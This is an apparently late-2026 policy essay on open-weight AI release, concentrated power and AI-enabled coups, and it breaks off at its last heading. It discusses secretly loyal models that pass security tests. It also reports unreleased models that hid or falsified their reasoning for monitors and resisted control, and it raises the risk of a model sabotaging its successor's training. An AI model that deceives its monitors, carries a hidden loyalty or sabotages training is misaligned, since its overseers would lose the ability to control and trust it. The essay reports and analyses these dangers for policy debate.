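People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and ordered an assault on the Russian parliament, but commanders and soldiers would not carry it out, and the coup collapsed within days. Even an established dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

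Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that pass their security tests and then act for that leader after an army has adopted them. Or a few executives or officials with exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could use them to gain power until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

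The best argument for spreading powerful AI is the danger of one person or group having exclusive access to it. Today, an executive plotting a coup would need hundreds of talented accomplices, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. With sole control of a sufficiently capable model, the same executive could run thousands of copies that wouldn't refuse or leak the plan. If the legislature, the courts, rival companies and the press had comparable systems, they would have a much better chance of noticing the plot and resisting it.

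Releasing the weights would do less to block the other routes to power. A president with an army of obedient robots gets power from the robots, and citizens who download the same model don't get robots with it. Open weights might help outsiders look for a secret loyalty in the model, but if they missed it, the release would spread it to every user.

The remedies in *AI-enabled coups* are accordingly much broader than open release. Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to forbid their models to help with a coup, audit the models for secret loyalties, and protect them against tampering. They want companies to share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group has sole use of them. They also want governments to supervise the leading AI projects, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

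Some of these measures conflict with releasing the weights. Training a model to refuse to help plan a coup gives little protection once the plotters have a copy they can retrain. A parliament, a supreme court and several agencies could also all have access to a dangerous model without its weights being public. So the paper gives good reasons to break up exclusive access, but someone could accept all of them and still oppose releasing the weights to the public.

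Part of Zuckerberg's own plan looks worrying by the same reasoning. He wants the government to get checkpoints early and suggests it might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. That advantage would help the government repair power grids, but it would also give a few senior officials access to abilities that nobody outside the government and the AI companies had.

### What Zuckerberg concedes on biology

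In Open Forum, Wroe called it telling that Zuckerberg had "exempted" biological threats from the balance-of-power strategy. Wroe was responding to a week of publicity that included a *Wall Street Journal* article, and "exempted" is too strong a description of the longer essay.

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg says that bioterrorism and hacking call for different strategies, but that in both cases defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers. He does not propose keeping models with dangerous biological knowledge out of public hands. He warns that restricting what individuals can access leads towards centralisation, and says the long-term answer to risks from new science is to speed science up.

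Zuckerberg concedes that biology is different. He calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents, and although he claims that giving everyone a superintelligent hacker or lawyer would make everyone safer, he never claims this about a virologist. So Wroe is right about the substance. For the most lethal kind of misuse, Zuckerberg relies much more on regulators and laboratories than on a balance among users.

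Zuckerberg also points out that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. That record is evidence about motives, but it predates the change Amodei fears, in which a model could supply the expertise.

### One system that outweighs all the others

Zuckerberg's concession on self-improving AI is more damaging to his theory. He expects that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then have more effective compute than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's hardware, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

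The arithmetic is simple. Suppose self-improving systems run on a share *f* of the world's compute and use it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. Their share of effective compute is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

With Zuckerberg's figure of *k* = 100, a system with 1% of the hardware has slightly more effective compute than everyone else put together. With 10% of the hardware, it has about 92% of all effective compute.

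He proposes that Meta and other like-minded companies build enough data centres to pursue self-improvement while still committing the "significant majority" of compute to people's own goals. Suppose they commit 80% to people and 20% to self-improvement. At *k* = 100, people would have about 4% of the effective compute, and even at *k* = 4 they would have only half.

Zuckerberg also suggests that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check one another. If five systems shared that 20% equally, each would have about 19% of the effective compute. They might well restrain each other, but people would still have only 4% and would have to hope that the contest among the five turned out well for them. Zuckerberg acknowledges this difficulty, writing that it is not clear there is any way to expect benevolence from superintelligence that people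 do not direct.

The best reply is that the discoveries might spread. If a laboratory published its system's efficiency gains, everyone could apply them, *k* would fall back towards 1, and people would again have most of the effective compute. This is a good argument for openness, though more for publishing methods than for releasing weights. Zuckerberg observes that AI companies copy innovations within months, but also that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. If the leading system kept improving during those two months, it would already have better methods by the time others copied its earlier ones.

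Alexander made this objection on Slate Star Codex in 2015. He thought that if AI improved slowly, there would be many roughly equal systems, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. If AI went from the intelligence of a cow to something far beyond humans within a month, there would be no point in making sure everyone had their own. Zuckerberg's theory of safety also depends on no system quickly getting far ahead of the others, and Alexander gives a plausible account of how one might.

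He also argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, the problem of aligning AI with individuals must already have been solved. But billions of people also adopted Meta's social networks, and Platformer notes that New Mexico has since designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Wide use shows that a product is pleasant or useful from day to day, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had a chance to escape human control.

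In September, Zuckerberg argued that markets give AI companies perfectly good incentives to keep their products under control (reported in Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*). Markets do punish a company whose agent deletes a customer's files. But they are much weaker at deterring catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and a runaway AI could do far more harm than that to the rest of the world.

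### Stability with 8.3 billion players

Wroe's main objection on Open Forum is that so many armed players might never reach a stable balance. Cold War strategists spent careers working out how to stabilize a nuclear standoff with mainly two players. Wroe sees no reason to think 8.3 billion people with superintelligence would easily find an equilibrium. Even if one exists, he fears "cyber and other security carnage" on the way to it.

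But the Cold War is a poor model for most of social life. A city of eight million stays peaceful because most residents have no wish to attack anyone and the police can overpower the few who do, not because each resident deters all the others. Zuckerberg has something like this in mind when he says that defenders must always have more resources.

This reply creates a problem for his argument, however. A police force that can overpower anyone is a concentration of power, and a government with better models and more compute than its citizens is one of the parties that might attempt an AI-enabled coup. Zuckerberg relies on a balance of power to restrain governments but also on defenders being more powerful than criminals, so he needs to explain what would restrain the defenders. At present, the main restraints are elections, courts and divided commands. Open weights might strengthen these a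 little, for instance by letting a newspaper analyse leaked documents without a company's permission, but could not replace them.

Wroe's worry about the transition is harder to answer. Zuckerberg would give defenders early access to checkpoints, which could prevent a lot of damage. But this works only if developers cooperate. An American agency cannot repair flaws before a foreign model is released if it first sees the weights when everyone else does.

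Wroe also proposes an alternative to both giving AI to everyone and leaving it to a government and one or two companies. He wants elected governments to regulate its release, allowing wider distribution as defences catch up. Zuckerberg could reply that an elected government might itself abuse exclusive access. Wroe can accept that and still prefer regulation to an irreversible release, because voters can remove the regulator.

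### Harms that allow no second try

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that concentrated power over AI is terrifying. But he complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack.

The complaint applies especially well to the passage on biology, where Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That approach is reasonable for spam or fraud, where the first cases are small and people can learn from them what to fix. But the first successful attack with an engineered virus might kill millions, and if the attacker had used an open-weight model, no one could recall it.

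Newton is less fair about delay. He says Zuckerberg treats any precaution that slows American releases by even a month as a safety hazard. The Meta essay does say that such a delay could add significant risk to American leadership, but it also says that when American companies have a longer lead, taking more time over new risks may produce safer solutions. Zuckerberg wants to decide case by case, though he clearly leans towards speed.

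A defender of release can answer that a seizure of power may be just as permanent, above all if obedient machines have replaced soldiers. But the two dangers may differ in timing. Someone who downloads a model that can help them make a pathogen could start work that week. A would-be dictator who needs a robot army has to build factories, win contracts and deploy the machines, and other people may notice in time to stop the attempt or to spread the technology then. This difference is a reason to delay releasing models with dangerous biological skills, but it is a weaker reason if a group could gain power mainly through hacking or persuasion, which need no factories and are easier to hide.

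### Access without power over the system

Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's stated goal but thinks Meta's plan would not achieve it. Shimabukuro, writing with help from Claude, summarises his response in a survey of reactions to the essay. Goertzel argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system itself. He uses the phrase "home ownership in a company town" for a situation in which everyone has a superintelligent agent but Meta keeps the power, because the agents run on its infrastructure and under its licences.

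Suppose two neighbours in a dispute both use Meta's agents. Neither has an advantage, as in the lawyer example, but Meta could raise the price for both, change what the agents will do, or cut both neighbours off. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not read a user's information, but that would not give the neighbours any say over the service.

Goodman (2026) traces the problem to hardware in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, noting that Zuckerberg himself expects compute to remain finite and that under his plan the companies that own it would decide how to allocate it. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt make a related point for the Lowy Institute, using Facebook's history. In 2015, Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to give everyone tools and information. In hindsight, they write, the main beneficiary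 was Facebook, which expanded into new markets. They expect Meta could likewise expand what its users can do while strengthening its own position.

One reply is that several companies would compete to provide AI. Zuckerberg wants multiple leading laboratories whose models have different values, and a user who dislikes one could switch to another. Such competition restrains prices, but it would do less to restrain abuses that all the companies had reason to commit, or that a government ordered all of them to commit.

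Releasing the weights is the better reply to Goertzel's objection, which is much weaker against a model that people can run without Meta. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta announced open weights for a model, Muse Glimmer, alongside the essay, and promised to release a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer, so its users don't need a data centre.

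But Zuckerberg does not promise to release everything. A year earlier he had said that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). In the 2026 essay he gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. He calls this a check on himself, but he also calls Meta founder-controlled, and a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the board. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) endorses the goal in its headline but calls him the last person to trust with delivering it.

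## The case for keeping the most powerful AI closed

Zuckerberg's worst case is a laboratory that builds a powerful AI and keeps it to itself. Others think such a laboratory should keep it, because they agree with him about how powerful AI will become. Scott Alexander argued for this in December 2015 and has since taken back part of the argument.

### The bomb that anyone could build

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex begins with an invented history. In 1920, a group of rich and learned people foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first country to get it will rule the world. Uranium is scarce, so one country could control the supply. The group therefore pays physicists to design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the engine of a Model T Ford. But any mistake in building it sets off the bomb and destroys half the planet. The group sends instructions to every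 household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week botched bombs have destroyed both hemispheres.

In the parable, the builders' mistakes are enough to kill everyone even if nobody means any harm, so it is more about loss of control than about misuse. Alexander thought that worrying about Dr. Evil missed the point, because he would count it as a victory if anyone, even a villain, could steer the first superintelligence.

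He described a race between two developers instead of a Dr. Evil. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test it for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start level. Dr. Good needs a head start, and might get one if the best researchers understand the stakes and join Dr. Good's team. But if Dr. Good then publishes the work so far, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the testing and switch the AI on.

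Alexander accepted that openness would suit a world where AI improves slowly and does what its owners want, but he doubted that we live in one. He thought AI might improve suddenly. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but it took only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He also thought AI might be hard to control. Google Maps still occasionally directed drivers over a cliff after years of refinement. Google can quietly fix such an error, but a system more intelligent than its makers might prevent them from correcting it.

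Eleven years later, he seems to have been wrong so far about how suddenly AI would advance, but closer to right about how hard it would be to control. His example of a sudden jump was an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by February 1. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, recounts that an Anthropic mathematician has now presented a proof made with an unreleased version of Claude. But the proof came after years of visible progress by several competing companies. Mills also reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Slow progress gives developers time to correct a mistake, but that helps much less if they have published the weights and can't recall them.

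### What Alexander got wrong about computing power

Alexander corrected himself in August 2026, at the end of *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan before they knew about compute, training or scaling. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone who had one could become a frontier lab. In fact, people who download a model "can use it but not improve upon it", which he finds less frightening.

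Alexander accounted for hardware in the 2015 essay by giving Dr. Amoral a supercomputer, but he badly underestimated how much hardware a developer would need. He supposed that once researchers had found a few basic principles, they might reach human intelligence by changing one line of code to simulate 100 billion neurons, and superintelligence by adding a zero to that number.

Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports AI's scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power that goes into it. Each tenfold increase in computing power is expensive. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it on a few rented machines, but can't afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training its successor.

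This makes a careless race among thousands of amateurs much less likely. It does nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers only has to run the model. Alexander's phrase is also slightly too strong. People who download a model can improve it at particular tasks by fine-tuning, and a government or company that already owns data centres could use a published model to catch up. Dr. Amoral is therefore still a threat, but is now more likely to be a well-funded rival than a hobbyist. If models become good enough at AI research to find much cheaper ways of training, the worry about amateurs could return.

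### Bostrom on the effects of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first careful academic treatment of the question. Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific findings, so his conclusions only partly apply to the release of model weights.

He thinks almost any openness is desirable in the short term. Publishing lets more people use existing techniques at very little cost, and he expects the economic benefits to outweigh the harms. The medium-term effects are harder to judge. Companies pay for research partly because secrecy and patents let them profit from it, so requiring everyone to publish might reduce investment. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress.

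For the long term, he asks how openness affects two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem worse mainly by shrinking the leading developer's advantage over its rivals. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them are likely to be close to the lead at the same time. Suppose a team needs six months to make an otherwise finished AI safe. It can wait that long if it has a year's lead, but if its lead is only a month, waiting would let a less careful team go first. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

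*Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, while Raschka's December estimate was about three months. If a laboratory stopped for six months, anyone could then be able to download a model as good as its own or better. But its closed competitors might pass it sooner. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a delay of just six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Keeping weights private therefore wouldn't be enough to make a long pause possible.

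An early post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, illustrates this. Before OpenAI existed, the London laboratory DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work. OpenAI became a close competitor, and the post warns that two teams in that position may both rush because each trusts itself more than the other. The post also blames OpenAI for sharing its results. But a competitor that kept its results secret would have shortened DeepMind's lead too, so part of the complaint applies to every new frontier laboratory, including Anthropic.

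On the political problem, Bostrom grants the advocates' main point: openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. Who gains instead depends on what is scarce. In a footnote he supposes that building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* has it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group is therefore

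(*q*/*p*)^*k*

times as likely as the loner to have all *k* ideas.

Suppose *ry* is 0.1 and *n* is 10. If building the AI takes one idea, the large team is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the small one. If it takes five, the large team is about 13,000 times as likely. It nearly always wins when everyone works in secret, because each team must find all five ideas itself. But if everyone publishes, they may all be looking for the last idea, and a small team has a real chance. Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic. If the scarce resource is computing power rather than ideas, openness shifts influence towards whoever can buy the most of it. Alexander's correction suggests that the present is closer to this case.

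Bostrom also argues that having many independent powers is dangerous in itself. He uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which might represent many people or only a few. Openness makes a singleton less likely. But if some future technology makes attack easy and defence impractical, one of many independent powers will eventually use it, and a singleton might be able to prevent that. He thinks the political effects of a closer race probably raise the risk of human extinction and comparable disasters on balance.

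Advocates of open release have good reason to resist this last step. Nobody could vote out or defeat a bad singleton, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely a good one is. He also concedes that people who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to favor a close race, because it improves their chances of sharing in the benefits.

His advice depends on the kind of openness. Laboratories should share safety methods, as long as this reveals little else. They should also be open about their goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners on safety. Publishing what their systems can do helps society prepare but may intensify the race. A laboratory might publish its science and code at first and stop later, but he notes that a laboratory that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share advanced AI.

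Bostrom also sees an advantage in letting outsiders examine AI systems. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. An exceptionally careful group might do better by keeping out less conscientious outsiders, but he adds in a footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptional.

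### Amodei's statement of July 27, 2026

Amodei is now the best-known critic of releasing dangerous models, but he doesn't want to outlaw open ones. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

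His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their makers didn't intend. He thinks open models may pose more of these risks than closed ones, because developers lose control of them on release. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

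He asked for three measures. The first two are to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. The third is that "All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks even the Chinese Communist Party might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons because they endanger it too.

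Amodei agreed with much of the industry's open letter but rejected two claims he took it to make: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

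How much models help attackers is an empirical question, but equal access to them does not necessarily put attackers and defenders in balance. An attacker and a health ministry can get the same advice from a model. To act on it, the attacker may need only a small laboratory, while the ministry needs clinical trials, factories and millions of willing patients.

### What happens to an open model that fails the test

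Amodei doesn't say what should follow if an open model turns out to be dangerous. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander wrote that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. As far as he could tell, Amodei hadn't addressed this in his statement beyond inviting readers to draw "the obvious conclusion".

Suppose a closed model and an open model have the same dangerous knowledge of virology. If the closed model fails a safety test, its owner can add filters, limit the riskiest topics to approved laboratories, and submit it again. The open model's developer can't rely on filters or refusals, and must remove the knowledge or keep the weights private. So if failing a test has any consequences, the same rule will block some open models but allow equally capable closed ones. If nearly every frontier model becomes dangerous in this way, the rule will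 keep the frontier closed without banning open weights as a category.

Alexander's remark is mostly fair. In Amodei's defence, the statement says testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and it mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make them safer. If those strategies work, some powerful open models could pass the tests. But Axios notes that Anthropic has also proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't let airliners carry passengers if they fail certification. Amodei could have said plainly that he would keep some open models off the internet. That position is defensible and much narrower than a ban on open models, since a small one for translating legal documents would be unaffected.

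Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. An American regulator could stop Meta, but not Moonshot, from publishing a model, so Amodei needs China's agreement.

### What closed laboratories stand to gain

In the same statement, Amodei wrote that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". Anthropic would still benefit if rules kept strong open models off the market, since a business that runs such a model on its own machines may no longer need to pay for Claude. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that when Amodei called for slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

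But commercial interest doesn't explain the dispute very well, because Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and both signed the open letter. In any case, the conflict of interest is a reason for outsiders to test Amodei's claim about viruses, not to dismiss it.

A related complaint is that a company so worried about AI shouldn't be at the front of the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy its safety practices, for example because job candidates tell those competitors that they chose Anthropic for its practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, since Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Amodei also concedes that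 a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks the effect is weaker. His argument therefore supports having a careful company near the front more than it supports having one in first place.

### Who restrains the companies that keep it

The hardest objection to answer is that keeping the most powerful AI closed leaves the few companies that have it unchecked. If nobody else has comparable AI, it would be easier for those companies to seize power.

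Alexander's argument on Slate Star Codex relied mainly on the government, which he expected to act against any company powerful enough to compete with it. He added that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage. That isn't much evidence, since it is one lucky case and the monopoly lasted only four years.

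The American government can act against an AI company. Before Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, citing undefined national security concerns. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that uses closed models this way has good reason to stop a company from abusing them, but less reason to limit its own use.

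### Models for internal use only

By November 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a more extreme form of closure. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

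Employees and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

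Anthropic's reply is correct, and it matters to the case for closure. A model that does exactly what any user tells it would be dangerous in public, because some users would ask for a virus, but a few trustworthy employees could use it without much risk of an attack. A company could consistently withhold that model from the public and still use it internally. But if a model deceives the people supervising it, withholding it from customers doesn't protect anyone from what it might do inside the company, or to the outside world from there. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack.

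In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on December 2, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) worries particularly about companies using secret internal models to build their successors. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the training of the next model.

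He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a model for customers slows research, and the leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. He would therefore forbid companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days.

Patel's rule wouldn't require anyone to publish weights. Companies would still offer the model through their own services, with safeguards, and might make it refuse to do advanced AI research. The public would learn what the strongest systems could do, and no company could get far ahead in secret. But competitors could use those 90 days to distil the model. The rule also doesn't quite fit the obedient model, which might be acceptable inside a company but not outside it. Patel's argument is strongest for the kind of model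 that Mills' sources describe.

Amodei has moved somewhat in this direction. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to improve future models' capabilities. But nobody outside Anthropic would get the model during those 14 days, so the wait slows the company without reducing its exclusive access.

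### Evaluators inside the company

The main new check on closed laboratories is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving such access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

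In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a stake in the industry's growth.

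METR's first results under this arrangement were mixed. Anthropic's August risk report had covered the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. It is encouraging that an evaluator could disagree with Anthropic in public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

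Those redactions follow from the case for closure. If spreading the details of how to build powerful AI is dangerous, an evaluator can't safely publish them either. Evaluators' independence therefore matters more, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

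METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that Gyges is too pessimistic about METR's independence. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can warn the public but can't order Anthropic to stop using a model. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. Such a law could at least prevent a company from sending them away after an unwelcome report.

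## The view that AI is not dangerous enough for the charge to hold

Zuckerberg, Alexander and Amodei disagree about who should have powerful AI, but they all take seriously the idea that it could determine who governs, or whether anyone survives. Many defenders of open models expect nothing so dramatic. They think societies can handle the dangers of AI much as they handled those of the internet, and that publishing one more model usually adds little danger. The inconsistency charge assumes that AI gives great power to whoever has it. People who reject that assumption don't contradict themselves by favouring open release, although they may be wrong about the danger.

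### How to measure what a release adds

A chatbot that describes a deadly virus is less alarming if Wikipedia describes it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk and set out six steps for estimating it. One of their examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. **Name the threat**, including who would carry it out. Hackers, from individuals to state-sponsored groups, use a model to search software automatically for flaws.
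2. **Describe the existing risk**, without open models. Hackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software makers could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and add layers of protection so that one flaw didn't expose everything.
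4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search. The provider of a closed model could watch for abuse, but might struggle to tell a criminal from a security engineer, since both would ask for the same thing.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
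6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assesses marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology. It found that this risk was low for the automated detection of software vulnerabilities. But its method doesn't always favour release. The same steps found a high marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, some of the models ran on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

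Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. Researchers had therefore not established how much risk open models added, but this does not show that the added risk was small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the question as unsettled.

The method's inventors acknowledged its limits. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The inventors also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative, so using the method to show that a release is safe doesn't address loss of control.

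### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper with others, extended this outlook to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal, like electricity and the internet, because they think that it will transform the economy over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it, and that people can stay in control of it. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

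Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control depends on separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model may be capable of running a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on giving it good aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on limiting its power. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

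They think the main defences against misuse must also lie outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but a spam filter can still catch the fraud. If a model's refusals do little to prevent harm, a developer gives up little protection by publishing the weights, which lets people remove those refusals. But the email example favours this conclusion, because someone who asks how to make a virus more contagious reveals much more about their purpose.

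Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the methods for building AI are widely known. They also argue that it is brittle, because a single theft can end the protection a society gets from keeping weights secret.

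"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists open releases among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends that governments pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would affect only future releases, however.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, restated the case. It argued that limits on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and restrictions might gain a few months at most. It recommended putting that effort into strengthening hospitals, schools and power grids, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also pointed out that automated tools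 called fuzzers, which anyone could download, had been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years.

A few months could matter a lot to a software maker with dangerous flaws to fix, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that restricting access might help in the short run. Resilience also requires many public bodies to act together, and they admit the American government isn't known for doing this well. Society may be able to become resilient, but that is a weak reason to publish a dangerous model before it has.

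### Openness unless the evidence is strong

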